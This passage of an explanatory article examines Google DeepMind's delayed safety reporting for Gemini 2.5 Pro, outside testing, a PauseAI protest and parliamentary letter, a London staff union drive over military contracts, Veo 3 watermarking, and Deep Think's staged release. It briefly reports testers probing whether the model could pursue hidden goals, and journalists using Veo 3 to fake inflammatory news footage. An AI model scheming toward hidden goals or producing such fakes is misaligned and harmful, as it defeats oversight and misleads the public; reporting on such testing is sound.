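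Even if testing at intervals is safe, it does not explain why the report was missing. If Google relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0, it could have published those results and its reasoning on 25 March. According to Woodside, Google had published no results from dangerous-capability tests since the previous June, so the public could not see the evidence for either model.

### The outside testers

The 28 April card mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. According to the June report, outside groups tested the 6 May version, which came out six weeks after the model's first release. They did not test the final version. Google paid them and gave them several weeks with the model on AI Studio, where they could turn off the safety filters.

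One group tested whether the model could pursue hidden goals, and found it about as capable of this as other models but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Another found the model markedly better at hacking than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts who posed as people planning a chemical or biological attack got detailed information from the model, but the steps were too general to use. The groups chose their own methods and wrote their own reports, but Google's staff rated how serious the findings were, and the public got only a summary.

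In August 2025 Google DeepMind told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute. It added that the institute, which is part of the British government, had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The institute's testing therefore had no influence on the decision to release the model.

### Did Google break its promises?

The White House commitments and the G7 code both call for reports on significant new releases. Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 28 April it covered dangerous capabilities. Google's best defence is that neither document sets a deadline. Requiring reports on release day might also lead testers to rush their work.

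But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model, and regulators or rivals are deciding whether to worry about it. By the time the results came out, hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about a month. If Google had meant "within five weeks", it could have said so when it signed. It followed the literal wording of these two promises, but most readers would have expected a report much sooner.

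The first Seoul commitment is to assess a model's risks before deploying it. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of this commitment by publishing late and omitting outside tests from the first card. Google says it ran safety tests before the release, and the commitment requires companies to consider outside tests only "as appropriate". Whether Google also violated the commitment's literal terms depends on when it tested for dangerous capabilities, and on whether a forecast from Gemini 2.0 counts as an assessment of Gemini 2.5.

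Google's case is weakest on the eighth Seoul commitment, which is to explain how, if at all, governments take part in testing. Google did not answer Nolan and Kahn's direct question in April. It then published three versions of the card and a technical report, none of which mentioned any government, and confirmed the British institute's role only in August, five months after the model's release. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. The lack of a deadline is a poor excuse, because Google could have answered in one sentence without waiting for any test to finish.

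Other companies did no better. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool and said it would not publish one for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report on it by late August.

### The protest, the letter and later reporting

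On Monday 30 June, PauseAI supporters gathered near Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London. In its notice for *The Google DeepMind Protest*, PauseAI asked Google to have outsiders test its models before release and to publish the results. Loubser describes a mock trial of the company outside its offices in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*.

On 29 August, PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories.

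*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would rule out the "experimental" defence. The letter also asked for safety reports on a fixed timetable, and for the names of all outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google DeepMind did not announce a timetable, but replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the British institute.

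By then, Google had published at least one model card more quickly. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day subscribers got access to Deep Think.

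## The union drive, Veo 3 and Deep Think

On 26 April 2025, ten days after Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff had been seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The CWU is a British union that has traditionally represented postal and telecoms workers. The staff wanted to challenge the company's decision to sell AI to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government.

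The figure of 300 came from unnamed people. Three people involved in the drive had spoken to the newspaper, according to Radiance Weekly's *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionise to Challenge Links to Israeli Military* (2025). Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025) says neither Google nor the union immediately responded to its questions. Organisers have a reason to make a campaign look large, so the number is best treated as an estimate. Tech Monitor put the laboratory's British workforce at roughly 2,000, so 300 people would be about 15% of it.

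### The weapons pledge and Project Nimbus

The staff had two main grievances. One was that Google had dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published a set of AI Principles that included the promise. It removed the promise in February 2025. According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind UK Workers To Unionise Over AI Sales*, it also dropped a pledge not to pursue technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm".

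Google announced its new principles on 4 February, the same day as version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. The new principles refer to international law and human rights but no longer rule out any category of product, so staff who object to a military contract can't point to a company rule that plainly forbids it.

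The other grievance was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. There is good evidence that this includes the defence ministry. TIME reported in 2024 on a draft contract that gave the ministry its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* describes the contract as serving both the government and the military.

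Google has said publicly that Nimbus is for ordinary computing by government ministries and is not aimed at classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. Its leaders have apparently told staff the same. A DeepMind employee wrote, in a statement that the union shared and The Verge Today (2026) published, that leadership had "repeatedly told us" the technology was for administrative purposes. The employee argued that even administrative help makes the war in Gaza cheaper and more efficient to fight.

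Google's account could be true even if the defence ministry is a customer, since a ministry can use a cloud service for its payroll. The evidence that DeepMind's own models have helped Israel to fight is much weaker. One worker told the Financial Times that staff were "putting two and two together", which is an inference. The developer who spoke to The National said that Israel "can" use such models to analyse drone footage. There had also been reports that Israel's army used AI to choose targets, but NDTV does not link those systems to Google.

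Staff had tried other ways of getting answers. The same developer said leaders had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and had replied to questions at staff meetings with "non-answers" from the communications team. Open protest was risky, since Google had fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Nimbus. Google said they had physically obstructed colleagues and refused to leave the building.

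### The request for recognition

The unions did not formally ask Google for recognition until a year after the Financial Times report. By then staff had a new grievance, Google's agreement in late April 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics feared the deal could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against it. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had agreed to similar terms, while Anthropic had refused.

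On 5 May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's staff in Britain. They had four demands:

- Google should stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Individual employees should be able to refuse to work on a project for moral reasons.

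Only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the CWU took part in the vote, and 98% of them supported the request. The result doesn't show what the rest of the staff thought. Several headlines were therefore misleading when they said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. Google was right to reply that "there has been no vote to unionize", since nobody had yet balloted the whole workforce.

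Google turned down the request on 19 May but offered to negotiate through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. This opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order Google to recognise them. The Communication Workers Union expected a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months" (*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

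The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December 2026, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that 1,200 London employees would vote soon. Her article mostly gives the union's side, because it draws on two anonymous supporters of the union and on Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who took part in the drive. Liguori resigned because she believed that the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. She also made public an employment contract that bars researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. According to Steinhorn, the company is looking to amend that clause, including for people who have already signed it.

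A wider campaign also seeks union recognition across Google's British workforce. In Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, the organisers cite the mass layoffs of 2023, reorganisations and concerns about pay, and do not mention military work. Google had no recognised union in Britain when the DeepMind staff made their request. In November 2026 it agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including the one in King's Cross. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change in the law* that unions had just gained a legal right to enter workplaces.

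### What a recognised union could do

The DeepMind drive benefited from a change in the law. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), since 6 April 2026 a union applying for compulsory recognition has had to show that at least 10% of the workers concerned are members, but no longer that a majority would probably support recognition. To win a ballot, it now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast. Under the old rules, at least 40% of all the workers concerned also had to vote in favour.

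In a workforce of 1,200, the union would need 120 members to apply. If 500 people then voted, 251 votes would win, whereas the old rules would have required 480. The organisers hope more than half the staff will vote, which would make it harder for Google to dismiss the result as the view of a minority.

Winning recognition would not give the staff a say over Google's customers. Compulsory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, and Google has told the organisers that their negotiating rights stop there. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, part of the wider campaign, likewise asks for bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays". A recognised union also has some rights to information and consultation. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), these cover large-scale redundancies, transfers of staff to another employer and, if the union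 asks, health and safety and training. An employer must also disclose information that the union needs for bargaining. None of these rights obviously extends to a contract with a defence ministry.

Google could agree to bargain over more than the law requires, so the union's influence would depend mainly on how much the company fears losing its researchers. Steinhorn's sources think those researchers are hard to replace. Some staff have suggested a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. But British law protects strikers only in disputes over matters such as their own terms of employment and duties. A demand for the right to refuse military work would probably qualify more easily than a demand that Google drop a customer. The right to refuse therefore looks like the most achievable of the four demands, although Google could still give the work to someone else.

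### Veo 3

On 20 May 2025, at its annual developer conference, Google I/O, Google announced two products that raised safety questions of their own. Veo 3 generates short video clips from a written description. Unlike earlier versions, it also produces sound, including background noise and speech that matches the speakers' lips. Google first offered it to American subscribers on a plan that cost about $250 a month.

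The main safeguard that Google announced was SynthID, an invisible watermark. Google puts it into every clip, and software can detect it. Google also blocks some requests that break its content rules. At the conference it presented a tool for checking whether a file contains the watermark, but at first only a limited group of testers could use it.

In early June TIME published a test of these safeguards. Its journalists used Veo 3 to make realistic footage of events that had never happened, including a crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple in Pakistan and an election worker shredding ballots. The clips contained visible errors, but experts told the magazine that such footage could stir up unrest if somebody posted it with a false caption during a breaking news story. The test did not measure how often Veo 3 would refuse such requests or how many viewers the footage would fool.

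Google began adding a visible watermark at about the same time, except on clips that its top-paying subscribers made in Flow, its film-making tool. TIME found the mark small and easy to crop out. An invisible watermark is harder to remove, but it helps only if people can check for it. Even then, a viewer angered by a clip of a burning temple may share it without checking.

None of the Frontier Safety Framework's four domains at the time covered fake news footage, so Veo 3 could pass every test in the framework and still produce the clips that TIME made. Google publishes a model card for Veo 3 and last updated it in January 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

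### Deep Think

The other product was Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro for difficult problems. A reasoning model normally works through a problem in one long chain of written steps. Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and can compare, revise or combine them before it answers. Given a geometry problem, for example, it might try one solution with coordinates and another with similar triangles, then drop the first if the algebra becomes unmanageable. This takes more computing power and time than a single attempt.

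In May Google reported that Deep Think had scored 49.4% on the problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which students write full proofs. It scored 80.4% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and 84.0% on MMMU, which combines questions with images such as charts and diagrams.

Google did not release Deep Think to the public that day, and instead gave access to a group of trusted testers. It wrote that it was taking extra time for "more frontier safety evaluations" and advice from safety experts because the model was advancing the frontier. Cost may also have been a reason, since a mode that uses so much computing power is expensive to offer widely.

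Subscribers to the $250 plan got access to Deep Think on 1 August, 73 days after the announcement. The public version was faster than a related version that could spend hours on a problem and had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the model card, Google reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with mass-casualty attacks (CBRN Uplift 1). Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold only in cybersecurity. Google said it was putting in place countermeasures it had planned for the critical levels.

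The order of events was almost the reverse of that for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| First users | The public, on the day of the announcement | Selected testers |
| First model card | 22 days after public release | Day of public release |
| Results on dangerous capabilities | 34 days after public release | Day of public release |

With Deep Think, Google followed the order that Doshi had described in April, getting feedback from a small group and publishing its results before releasing the model more widely. It could have done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although at some commercial cost, because rivals were releasing strong models every few weeks. Deep Think was a variant of a model that Google had tested only months earlier, yet it triggered the CBRN alert by crossing a threshold that the original had not. If Google had released it first and reported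 later, people could have used it for weeks before outsiders learned of the alert.
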